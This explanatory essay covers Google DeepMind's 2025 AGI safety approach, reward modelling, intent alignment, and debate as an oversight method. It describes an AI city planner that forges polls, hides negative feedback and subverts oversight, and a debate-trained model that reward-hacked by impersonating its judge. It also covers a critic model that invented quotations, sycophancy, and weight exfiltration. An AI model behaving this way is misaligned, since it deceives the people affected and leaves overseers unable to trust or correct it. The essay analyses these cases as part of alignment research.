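# Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety approach and the question of which values AI should follow

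## What alignment means and who works on it at Google DeepMind

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act in keeping with what people want or value. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and the maker of the Gemini models, safety researchers study how to make a system follow a standard that its developer has chosen. They do this work with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Ethics researchers at the laboratory study which standard an AI system ought to follow and who may choose it.

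A user might ask an AI assistant to book two seats for a Friday evening film that has sold out. The user wants to see the film. The company that built the assistant wants a satisfied customer and no dispute with the cinema. The public, including the people who already hold tickets, wants bookings to be honored. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this case in which the assistant hacks into the ticketing system and takes other people's seats. The user may never have considered this, so the assistant has pursued a goal that the user did not have.

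Suppose the user does consider hacking the cinema and tells the assistant to go ahead. The assistant is then doing exactly what its user wants, so making it follow the user more closely would not fix the problem. In another case, which involves no crime, the assistant does what its developer wants. The company earns a commission from a cinema across town, and the assistant steers the user there although a nearer one has seats.

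The technical question in alignment is how to make an AI system follow any given target. The normative question is which target it ought to follow and who has the right to decide. If the assistant hacks the cinema unasked, its makers have a technical problem. If the user asks for the hack, or the company profits from the detour, the makers face the normative question of whose wishes count and within what limits.

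Ordinary language makes the questions easy to confuse. Within a few paragraphs, Dragan and colleagues write that AGI has to be aligned with human values, that misalignment means pursuing a goal different from human intentions, and that they want systems to follow human instructions accurately. For most requests, the choice among values, intentions and instructions makes no difference, but it does in the sold-out cinema example. An AI that steals seats follows the instruction as worded but not the intention of a user who expected an ordinary purchase, and aligning the AI with human values leaves open whether those are the user's values or the ticket holders'. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has drawn up a fuller list of what AI could be aligned with.

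### How developers train a language model

Most current assistants are built on a language model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that might come next. The network does this using a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers start with random weights and run the network over an enormous body of text. At each point, an automatic procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Northeastern University, tells Mounk that developers strengthen the network's connections when it gets an answer right, weaken them when it gets one wrong, and repeat this billions of times.

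The result is good at continuing text but not necessarily helpful. Given a request for cinema tickets, it may well continue with a second customer's request, because such requests often follow one another in text. Developers therefore train the model further. Usually they first have people write good answers to sample requests and adjust the model to imitate them. Then they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's own answers and developers adjust the model based on those judgements. Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped invent this method (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

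In this method, a human rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. No company could hire enough raters to judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score any answer. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), DeepMind researchers proposed this arrangement as a general approach to alignment, in which user feedback trains the reward model and the reward model supplies the reward from which the AI system learns.

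A common way to turn comparisons into scores assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With equal scores the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The developers adjust the reward model until its scores fit the raters' choices.

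In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is only an estimate of what people prefer. When trained hard to raise its score, a language model tends to find answers that score well without being good. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means that a system meets the goal its makers specified but not in the way they intended.

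The same arithmetic shows how a technical procedure can settle a normative question. Suppose raters compare two replies to the request for the sold-out film. Reply A offers a later screening, reply B links to a resale site, and 60 raters in 100 prefer A. A reward model that fits these choices gives A a lead of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If β is the weight of the penalty, training that reaches the best possible balance of score and penalty multiplies the odds of A against B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). If the starting model gave the two replies equally often and β is 1, the finished model gives A 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preferences. If β is 0.1, the odds become (60/40) to the power of 10, about 58 to 1, and users see A around 98% of the time, even though only 60% of raters preferred it. Whether the preferences of the other 40% should count for so little is a question about fairness,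 and whoever set β has answered it, perhaps without noticing. Choosing the raters and writing their guidelines raise the same kind of question earlier in the process.

Alignment also poses a purely technical difficulty. Raters and reward models judge what a system produces, but Bau calls the network's internal process a mystery. A model that never hacks ticketing systems will therefore earn the same test score as one that refrains only when it detects a test.

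### Intent alignment

In 2018 Christiano deliberately defined "alignment" narrowly, calling an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. In an interview with Filan (2021), he called this property "intent alignment" to distinguish it from broader uses of the word. His definition is a useful reference point for the whole field, though he has never spoken for DeepMind on this. As of late 2026, he leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, after two years as head of safety at the US government's main AI agency.

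Intent alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that misreads a calendar and books the wrong Friday still counts as aligned, because it was trying to do what the user wanted. Christiano's own example is a helper who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, mistakenly believing that apples are what the person wants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* set a more demanding standard the same year, asking for agents that both understand their user's intentions and robustly achieve them. The assistant that booked the wrong Friday would not meet that standard.

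Christiano conceded that the definition is imprecise. It is not obvious what "trying" means for a neural network, and we cannot simply infer a system's motives from the score it was trained to raise. He pointed out that natural selection optimised humans for reproduction, yet most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible. He thought "what the person wants" was even harder to define.

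An AI system with intent alignment need not have good values. In the earlier example of a user who knowingly asks for stolen seats, an assistant with good values would refuse, on most views of what good values are. An assistant aligned with the user's intent would go ahead if it had no other commitments. An assistant aligned with the company would presumably refuse, since the company does not want a lawsuit, but it would also send the user across town to earn the commission. The definition of intent alignment does not specify whose wishes count, and DeepMind's researchers have made different choices over time. In 2018 they used the user's intentions as the reference point, while *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment by reference to the developer's.

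One reason to accept such a thin notion of alignment is that a capable system that works against people seems far more likely to cause a catastrophe than one that tries to help but sometimes makes mistakes. It therefore makes sense to isolate the problem of motives and work on it first. A well-motivated system could also help with the remaining problems. It would ask whether the user prefers apples or oranges when the answer matters, and it might in time help people work out what they want on much larger matters.

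The argument is weakest where people's wishes can be influenced. Suppose the assistant praises the cinema across town so skilfully that the user comes to prefer it. By the time it makes the booking, it is doing what the user wants. One can reply that the user did not want to be influenced in this way, and that an assistant truly trying to serve the user would have known that. This reply is fair, but it relies on an account of which influences are legitimate, and the definition doesn't provide one. Christiano himself came to think it was a mistake to use a definition to decide which research should come first. Intent alignment identifies one problem clearly enough to work on, but how urgent the others are has to be argued separately.

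### The safety researchers and the ethics researchers

The paper by Shah and colleagues, which has thirty authors, is the main statement of the safety group's programme. Google DeepMind announced it on 2 April 2025. Rohin Shah is the first author, and Anca Dragan and Shane Legg are among the senior authors listed last. All three signed the accompanying post with their colleague Four Flynn. Legg co-founded DeepMind, and at the time of the post he was Chief AGI Scientist and led the company's AGI Safety Council, which analyses AGI risks and recommends safety measures. The council works with a separate internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which assesses research and projects against the company's published AI Principles.

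Shah and Dragan were still publishing on safety for the company in September 2026, when Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* described them as DeepMind safety researchers. Their essay from that month addresses the technical problem of keeping AI models' written reasoning legible so that people can monitor it for deception.

Iason Gabriel is the central figure on the ethics side. MINT's profile, *Iason Gabriel*, says he took a doctorate in political philosophy at Oxford, taught there, and worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan. It places him in what was then DeepMind's Ethics Research Team. An unofficial profile, me.sh's *Iason Gabriel*, says he joined the company in August 2017. He has published on the choice of values for AI since at least 2020. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics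 Colloquium* lists him among its 2026–27 speakers as a Senior Staff Research Scientist who leads the Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team, or HEART. The safety researchers also use the word "alignment" in their programme.

William Isaac and Laura Weidinger work in the same area, and both contributed to the report on the ethics of AI assistants that Gabriel and many colleagues published in April 2024. The philosopher Henry Shevlin (2026) lists his subjects at Google DeepMind as machine minds, human–AI relationships, and AGI and human flourishing. These researchers share a set of questions but do not form a single department.

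Since 16 September 2026, the two kinds of work have also had a common outlet, the DeepMind Institute. Curi (2026) reports in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that the institute is meant as a forum for researchers from Google, DeepMind and elsewhere. Legg is its managing editor. The first essays on its site include one by Shah and Dragan on legible reasoning and one by Stephen Cave, who argues that if AGI is to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. According to a disclaimer, the essays are not Google's official view.

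Google DeepMind's leadership changed in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who had led DeepMind since its founding in 2010, moved from head of the laboratory to chairman, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini development and frontier model research and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. This matters for any definition of alignment that refers to what "the developer" intends, because the developer is a company, and the people who set its intentions can change between one model and the next.

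DeepMind's division of labour raises two questions. The first is whether the work on values supplies a target towards which the safety researchers' methods could train a system. The second is whether a developer can reasonably set the normative question aside while it works on the technical one.

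## What the 2025 safety paper covers and what it leaves out

Shah and colleagues have a narrower goal than making AI good. They want to prevent severe harm, meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, and they describe their plan as a research agenda with many problems still open. Samuel Albanie, a co-author, told Daniel Filan in episode 45 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025) that the goal was a technical agenda for "some of the severe risks". That agenda leaves out most questions about which values AI should follow.

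Severe harm needs separate treatment because developers cannot learn about it by trial and error. For most risks of a new technology, the paper favours releasing the technology in stages, watching for problems and then tightening the safeguards, since premature rules can do more harm than good. This approach fails when a single incident could be catastrophic. The paper cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, because its scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis. An AI developer in a similar position has to choose precautions on limited evidence, and some may later prove unnecessary or even counterproductive.

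### The four risk areas

Shah and colleagues group the ways AI could cause harm by the precautions each would need. The groups depend mainly on who, if anyone, intends harm, because stopping a hostile user takes different tools from stopping a hostile AI system.

In misuse, the adversary is a user who deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, for example by having it help with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system itself, which knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For example, it might confidently give its overseers answers that it knows are wrong but that survive their scrutiny. Misalignment includes deception, scheming (in which a system hides its real goals) and unintended loss of human control.

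In a mistake, there is no adversary, and the AI system produces a short run of outputs that cause harm without knowing that they would have consequences the developer did not intend. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause a power cut because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In a harmless present-day case, an AI system took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick.

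Structural risks also lack an adversary, but they develop over a longer period, through interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems. A harm counts as structural if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. For example, if thousands of firms handed decisions to AI systems, each for sensible reasons, people might end up with little say over the economy even though no firm or system had done anything obviously wrong.

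The areas overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of its own weights, which would also involve misuse. Some familiar topics are also split between areas. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 treats loss of control over AI as one subject, while Shah and colleagues divide it into three. They class it as misuse if someone causes it deliberately, because they expect the right defences to resemble those against terrorists. They class it as misalignment if a system breaks free against everyone's wishes, and as a structural risk if people gradually give up control.

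*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* does not claim that its four areas cover everything. The blogger thezvi noted this in *On Google's Safety Plan* and asked how close to complete the list is. One gap follows from the definitions, because a harm the developer intends is neither misuse nor misalignment.

### Why mistakes and structural risks are out of scope

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out because they think ordinary safety engineering can handle them. Testing and similar practices have already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, though they admit this is partly because "severe" is a high bar. They recommend making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking their actions before they take effect, and deploying them in stages.

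The paper names two exceptions. An AI system doing original research could develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. Military rivals could put AI into high-stakes roles too early because each feared falling behind. The military case is also partly structural, because the AI would make the error but competition would have put it in that role.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" leaves out structural risks for a different reason, which is that each would probably need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that no AI company could create alone. The paper does not claim that these risks are unlikely. Deciding what counts as a solution, it adds, may require broad political discussion. A company can test whether its safeguards stop a hacker, but it has no comparable test for whether a society has kept enough control over its economy, because people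 disagree about how much is enough.

The paper's assumptions about the future narrow the scope further:

- **No human ceiling.** The authors see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human ability, so they look for ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors.
- **Short timelines are possible.** They consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore favour methods that developers can add to current training at short notice, and leave slower, more theoretical research to others.
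- **Acceleration.** AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress, which would speed up the research further. Safety researchers would then need AI help to keep pace.
- **Approximate continuity.** The authors expect no large jumps in general ability relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go in.

Continuity here is measured against research effort rather than calendar time, so progress can still be fast. If automated researchers did two years' worth of work in a month, abilities could leap within that month and the assumption would still hold. The assumption lets Google DeepMind concentrate on abilities it can already foresee and defer stranger ones, because it expects warning signs to come first. The paper focuses on a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and defers the new dangers of superintelligence,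 meaning AI far beyond human intelligence.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" defers these topics for lack of evidence, so better evidence could end the deferral. The paper also excludes structural risks, but better evidence would not change that, because the remedies are largely beyond a developer's control.

### Where questions of value drop out

The paper's definitions and aims exclude questions of value in three main ways. This is an interpretation, since the paper presents its risk areas as a way to sort precautions, not as a position on values.

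Shah and colleagues count harm as misuse or misalignment only if it goes against what the developer wants. A safety team can therefore compare a system's behaviour with the company's intentions without asking whether those intentions are good. Shah and colleagues liken misuse to "malicious use" as Miles Brundage and colleagues defined it in 2018, but that definition refers to people who use AI to undermine the security of others and does not mention the developer's wishes.

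In a footnote, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that it considers only a subset of what other researchers have discussed as alignment. Its example is "multi-multi alignment", a term from Andrew Critch and David Krueger, which concerns many AI systems serving many people. The paper would class most harms from failures of this kind as structural. When people want different things from AI, someone has to decide whose wishes prevail, and this classification puts much of that problem outside the paper's scope.

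*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists structural risks but does not address them, which leaves out further questions of value. For individuals, it mentions AI companions and entertainment that crowd out real relationships and pursuits, a weaker sense of achievement as AI does more of our work, and difficulty knowing what to trust. For societies, it mentions a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities. Misinformation and inequality could strain democracies, and surveillance could make a dictatorship hard to remove. If AI systems turned out to be conscious, people would have to ask how to treat them. Internationally, AI could upset the balance between attack and defence by making deniable attacks easier.

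The same list includes value lock-in, which Shah and colleagues suggest could happen if everyone relied on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions. They call the listed problems serious, though they note that some may not amount to severe harm, and they leave all of them to future work.

Value lock-in does not fit neatly into the paper's definition of a structural risk. If everyone takes moral advice from one assistant, its developer could reduce the danger by changing that assistant, perhaps by training it to explain several moral views instead of recommending one. A more balanced assistant would not cure everyone's dependence on a single source, which could reasonably be seen as the real problem. But the developer still has far more influence here than it has over, say, inequality, because it chooses how the assistant answers moral questions.

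The third way concerns what counts as success. In a passage on AI control, Shah and colleagues say they focus on "avoiding catastrophic outcomes rather than building generally beneficial AI". AI control means putting safeguards around a system so that it cannot do serious damage even if it is misaligned. To argue that the safeguards are sufficient, a developer has to define the outcomes they must prevent. Few people would dispute that a system should not help start a pandemic, but they might argue for years about what a beneficial assistant would do. Shah and colleagues say the narrower aim makes undesired outcomes easier to define, though still not easy. The passage is about one kind of safety argument, but it refers back to the introduction, which makes severe harm the subject of the whole paper.

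*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets aside the question of which values AI should follow without saying so, at least not where a reader would expect it. Its discussion of concrete risks defers superintelligence, AI systems that edit their own weights, and goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it learns and reasons after training. Its statement of limitations mentions governance and structural risks. A short section on other research areas mentions the theory of idealised agents and the science of how neural networks learn, and the conclusion returns to misuse and misalignment.

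The definitions still involve values because they depend on the word "harm". Identifying a harm requires some view of what is bad for people, and a developer's intentions do not supply that view.

### What an AI system "knows"

A system is misaligned only if it knows that it is causing harm its developer did not intend. Because it is unclear what it means for a neural network to know something, Shah and colleagues restate this definition and call an AI system's behaviour misaligned if its outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words. A factor would count if researchers could detect it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the network's internal activity.

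Extrinsic reasons, by contrast, lie in the surrounding world. Suppose an assistant makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and has not told the assistant. The joke counts as a mistake because it causes distress for a reason the assistant had no way to know.

Intrinsic reasons can come from faulty training inputs or flawed reasoning inside the model, and often come from both. In one cited experiment, users asked a model to comment on an argument and told it whether they liked the argument. The model's verdict agreed with the user's view 80% of the time. Human raters may have rewarded answers that matched their own opinions during training. Part of the model may also have learned to detect the user's feelings and adjust the verdict to suit them.

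This idea of knowledge is very broad, covering even a loan system that marks down applicants from minority groups but cannot report doing so. It also covers sincere error. In another of the paper's scenarios, developers reward a trading system for making money and penalise it when they catch it trading on inside information. Undetected fraud therefore earns a reward, and the system may come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate. It is still misaligned, because the reason for its behaviour is in its training and its designers would reject that reason.

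*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* extends its definition of misalignment to a system that has learned to believe that its developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good. The system is misaligned if the action really is harmful, but if the developer is mistaken and the action does no harm, the system has disobeyed without meeting the definition. Telling these cases apart requires a moral judgement about whether the action is harmful, and the developer's intent cannot settle that.

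### The AI city planner

One scenario illustrates misalignment through paternalism. An AI system helping to plan a new city designs every neighbourhood with the same layout, which it considers optimal. It persuades the city planners to adopt the design, fabricates polls that show popular support, and hides records of negative feedback. It knows most people would not like the plan, but believes it is acting in their interest and that they would agree "if they knew better".

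Shah and colleagues suggest how such a system could arise. In their scenario, it sometimes earns rewards during training for changing people's minds. It learns to distrust human oversight and get around it, and it acquires the long-term goal of having its own plan adopted, when its goal should have been to build a city that people want.

The scenario involves the planners who use the system, the future residents and the developer. Under the formal definition, the system is misaligned because it causes harm for reasons its designers would not endorse, including a readiness to subvert oversight. But the scenario doesn't mention what the developer wants for the city. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" explains what is wrong with the system's goal by referring to what people want from the place where they will live, and it describes the deception as disempowering people. The residents'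 wishes are therefore part of the standard in this case.

The two standards would agree for most developers, since a company would presumably not want its planning system to forge polls. They would differ if the developer preferred uniform neighbourhoods and approved of the forgery. The forgery would wrong the residents just as much, but it would no longer go against the developer's intent.

The scenario also contains a puzzle about what the residents would want on reflection. The system believes that people would agree if they knew better, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that the system knows people would object if they had all the relevant information. Both can be true only if "knowing better" means more than having information, such as having better taste or a better sense of what makes a city good. In that case the system and the residents disagree about values,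 and more facts won't resolve the disagreement. The paper sides with the residents, as most people would. The reason cannot be that the residents are better informed, and it seems closer to the principle that people are entitled to decide how they live.

In its discussion of oversight methods, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* changes the standard again. It recalls its earlier definition of misalignment, which mentioned only the system's designers, but now refers to reasons the "designer/user" would not endorse. The change matters when designer and user disagree, as when a user asks for the stolen cinema seats. The definition of misuse settles that conflict in the developer's favour, but "designer/user" leaves it open.

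The change is probably just loose wording. Many of the proposed methods would work the same way whoever's judgement guided them. But the change makes the paper harder to summarise. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) describes misalignment as an AI taking action that its programmers did not intend. This definition omits the condition that the system knows what it is doing, so it would include mistakes such as the overloaded power line.

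### What the authors leave to society and governments

Shah and colleagues set no exact threshold for severe harm. They exclude harms that happen regularly, such as car crashes, so a self-driving car crash does not count. The permanent destruction of humanity clearly does. For cases in between, they write that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide, based on its tolerance for risk and its understanding of harm.

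Under this scheme, society decides whether a harm is serious enough to matter, and the developer's intent determines whether it counts as misuse or misalignment. In practice the company cannot wait for society to decide, because its staff have to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The paper acknowledges that the thresholds for such tests can be rather abstract. To test whether a model gives an amateur meaningful help towards building a biological weapon, for example, someone has to decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons to consider. Evaluators at the company will often decide this first, even if public bodies later revise it.

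The paper also calls governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work. If one developer protects its models well and another does not, an attacker can switch to the less secure model. Competition could also push companies to cut corners on safety, so the paper calls for broad agreement on standards. In their announcement of the paper, Dragan and colleagues go further, calling a coordinated international approach to governance critical.

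Technical research could still help with the excluded problems. Shah and colleagues argue that if developers can align a model to an arbitrary training target, regulators could then hold models to "fuzzy specifications", which are requirements too loose to write as exact rules. For instance, a legislature might require assistants to treat political opponents fairly. The legislature would have decided part of what the model ought to do, and the developer would need a way to train the model to do it.

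## How the safety paper would train a model to follow a chosen policy

Shah and colleagues assume that a model's designers already have a policy in mind for how it should behave, and they leave aside where that policy comes from. In their example, the model treats all users with equal courtesy, avoids both preaching and flattery, and follows instructions unless they conflict with another part of the policy. They write that the role of technical alignment is "to align the AI to a specific high-level ...". They worry that a very capable model may produce work that nobody at the company can evaluate, in which case nobody can tell whether it followed the policy.

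### Informed and amplified oversight

Overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI system "knew" when it produced an output and were correct whenever they endorsed one. Shah and colleagues call this principle informed oversight, and "knew" has the same broad sense as in their definition of misalignment. Suppose a system proposes a plan with harmful side effects and the overseer asks what they are. The system either describes them or decides to hide them, and an overseer who knew everything the system knew would see that decision in its internal processing. Informed oversight does not protect against mistakes, because in those cases the system did not foresee the harm.

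Amplified oversight is a more modest version that covers one input and one output at a time. Its aim is feedback as good as a human would give if they understood all the system's reasons for the output and had "unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision". Since the system may have reasons that no human would notice, researchers use AI to identify them.

The paper's example is an AI system that writes legal contracts. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that a contract of several thousand pages achieved what the clients wanted, too long for a single training example. A second AI system, trained to find flaws, could instead point to a few lines, and a lawyer could quickly judge whether they defeat the clients' purpose.

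This works well when the critic finds a real flaw. If the critic reports nothing, the lawyer has to trust that it searched hard and is not withholding a flaw it found. If it reports a flaw that isn't there, the lawyer may need help to recognize that the criticism is wrong.

### Debate between two copies of a model

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate to deal with both problems. Two copies of an AI system try to expose flaws in each other's answers, and a human judge decides which copy wins. One copy might claim that clause 212 caps the client's liability. The other wins if it can quote a definition on page 1,900 that removes the cap. Each copy has a reason to search hard for the other's errors, because exposing them helps it win.

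The judge reads only one of the many debates that could have taken place. If each statement allows ten sensible replies and the debate lasts six turns, there are a million possible debates. Reading one can be enough when both sides argue well, because each chooses the arguments most damaging to the other. In the theory of computation, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can in principle use debate to settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that many of these problems are far beyond what the judge could solve alone.

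The result depends on lies being easier to refute than to defend. A dishonest debater might claim that a clause binds the client's subsidiaries when discussing tax but deny it when discussing liability. A rule called cross-examination lets the opponent erase the debater's memory of the current discussion and ask it directly whether the clause binds the subsidiaries. The answer then counts in the main debate.

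Researchers still lack a full solution to another trick, called an obfuscated argument. For example, a debater might present an argument with 100 steps, one of them false, when neither side knows which. The honest debater could only guess where the error is, and would guess wrong 99 times in 100. Despite such problems, Shah and colleagues planned to concentrate their oversight research on debate, because they could study its theory before superhuman systems existed and test parts of it on current models.

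### Turning judgements into a trained model

Designers use the judges' verdicts to train a reward model, or they give a language model written rules and have it act as the judge. Since careful human verdicts are expensive, designers also try to get more information from each one. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, however long the judge thought about it. Written corrections and separate scores for each step of a long task convey more.

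A model that behaves well on ordinary requests may still fail on rare ones, or when it recognises that training is over. In robust training, designers, often helped by other AI systems, search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. They give priority to inputs where the judge is uncertain or the stakes are high.

Designers cannot produce some of the inputs that might make a model misbehave. For example, a deceptive model might misbehave only after seeing the factors of a number too large for its designers to factor. One proposal is to alter the model's internal activity so that it behaves as if it had seen the factors, and then train it out of any misbehaviour that results. Designers have to make the alteration carefully, because it could also make the model believe that they want the bad action. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping some tests out of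 training, because a model trained against every test may just learn to hide its faults. If training fails, security measures and monitoring serve as a second line of defence, limiting the harm a misaligned model can do.

### What the debate experiments have found

Early experiments made the debaters stronger than the judge by hiding information from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Over three rounds, the debaters argued for opposing answers and quoted passages, which a tool checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. With a single adviser, who was assigned the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, humans were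 right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when the lone adviser was.

Debate's advantage shrank when the judge had the same information as the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all nine. Debate had a clear advantage over a judge answering alone only when the judge could not see the source text, and even then the judge did no better than if it had read the text.

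Both experiments used models that had not been trained for debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate itself. Shah and colleagues say this raised judge accuracy by about 4%, a gain they call modest.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) later tested ways to combine human and AI judgement on a task companies already face. People and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy. The AI system was right on 87.7%, and a majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. But humans did better on the 280 sentences where the AI system was least confident, getting 71.3% right against its 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to humans raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the humans search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%,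 but showing them the AI system's verdict and confidence led them to rely on the system too much. The quotations stopped helping as raters gained practice.

A Google DeepMind team that included Shah ran the main test of debate as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. In one version, the model wrote solutions and the judge scored them. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

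Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. After 30% of training, about 90% of its solutions included remarks impersonating the judge or another participant. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without one, and did not collapse afterwards. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

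The critic also needed constraints. In preliminary runs without word limits, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer objections. A limit of up to 150 words on critiques prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations, which the judge often accepted as real.

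Human judges have since produced more encouraging results than AI ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A lone adviser did not help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. The human gain is real, but it left judges not far above the 50% they would get by guessing.

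*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers one explanation for the mixed results. It found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

All these experiments used questions with known correct answers. Even *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims that judges had to mark true or false. Kenton and colleagues warn that value judgements may be different, because a judge with no objective truth to check against may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or mere plausibility. An earlier study by Carro and colleagues did use subjective questions and found signs that judges favour whichever debater speaks second.

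### When judges agree on every fact

The following hypothetical case is not from the paper. A city asks an AI system to draft a contract with its water supplier, including a clause for severe droughts. Clause A rations water to all 100,000 households and costs each of them €50 (€5 million in total). Clause B cuts off 40 farms and costs each of them €100,000 (€4 million in total), which would put most of them out of business. The city has no legal way to compensate anyone. Two judges accept these figures. One prefers clause B because it does less damage overall. The other prefers clause A because she thinks it wrong to ruin a few people to spare everyone else a small expense.

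Debate could still help a lot here. A debater might show that the farms' losses are really €6 million, or that the wording of clause B would also cut off a hospital. It might find a third clause that both judges prefer. It might also point out that the first judge rejected the same reasoning in an earlier case, which might change his mind. Moral arguments sometimes persuade people, and a debate could present the best ones to them.

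If the judges still disagree after all this, neither debater has a hidden error to expose. The defender of clause A can give the same truthful speech to both judges and persuade only one. A philosopher who believes in moral truths might reply that one judge is mistaken and that a better debate would reveal it. That may be so, but the case for debate assumes that false claims are harder to defend than to refute, and nobody has shown that this holds for moral claims. In training, the model would learn to draft whichever clause its judges preferred.

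### Where value judgements return

Amplified oversight aims to match the verdict of someone with unlimited ability to reflect. Two such people should agree on whether clause B would cut off the hospital, but they might still disagree on whether to ruin the farms, however long they reflected. The designers then have to decide whose verdict the oversight should match.

They make a similar decision when they recruit judges. Khan and colleagues started with 30 people and kept 21, partly based on how well they agreed with one another. This is a sensible way to find careful readers when the questions have clear answers, but applied to the drought clause, it would remove people for holding a minority moral view.

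Panels of judges raise the same issue. Carro and colleagues found that a weighted vote among human judges increased accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, so on factual questions a company could test different panels and keep the most accurate. It could not do this for the drought clause, where the choice between a panel of farmers and a panel of city residents might decide the result. Discussion among judges doesn't guarantee fairness either. In panels of similar judges, minorities that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer corrected it.

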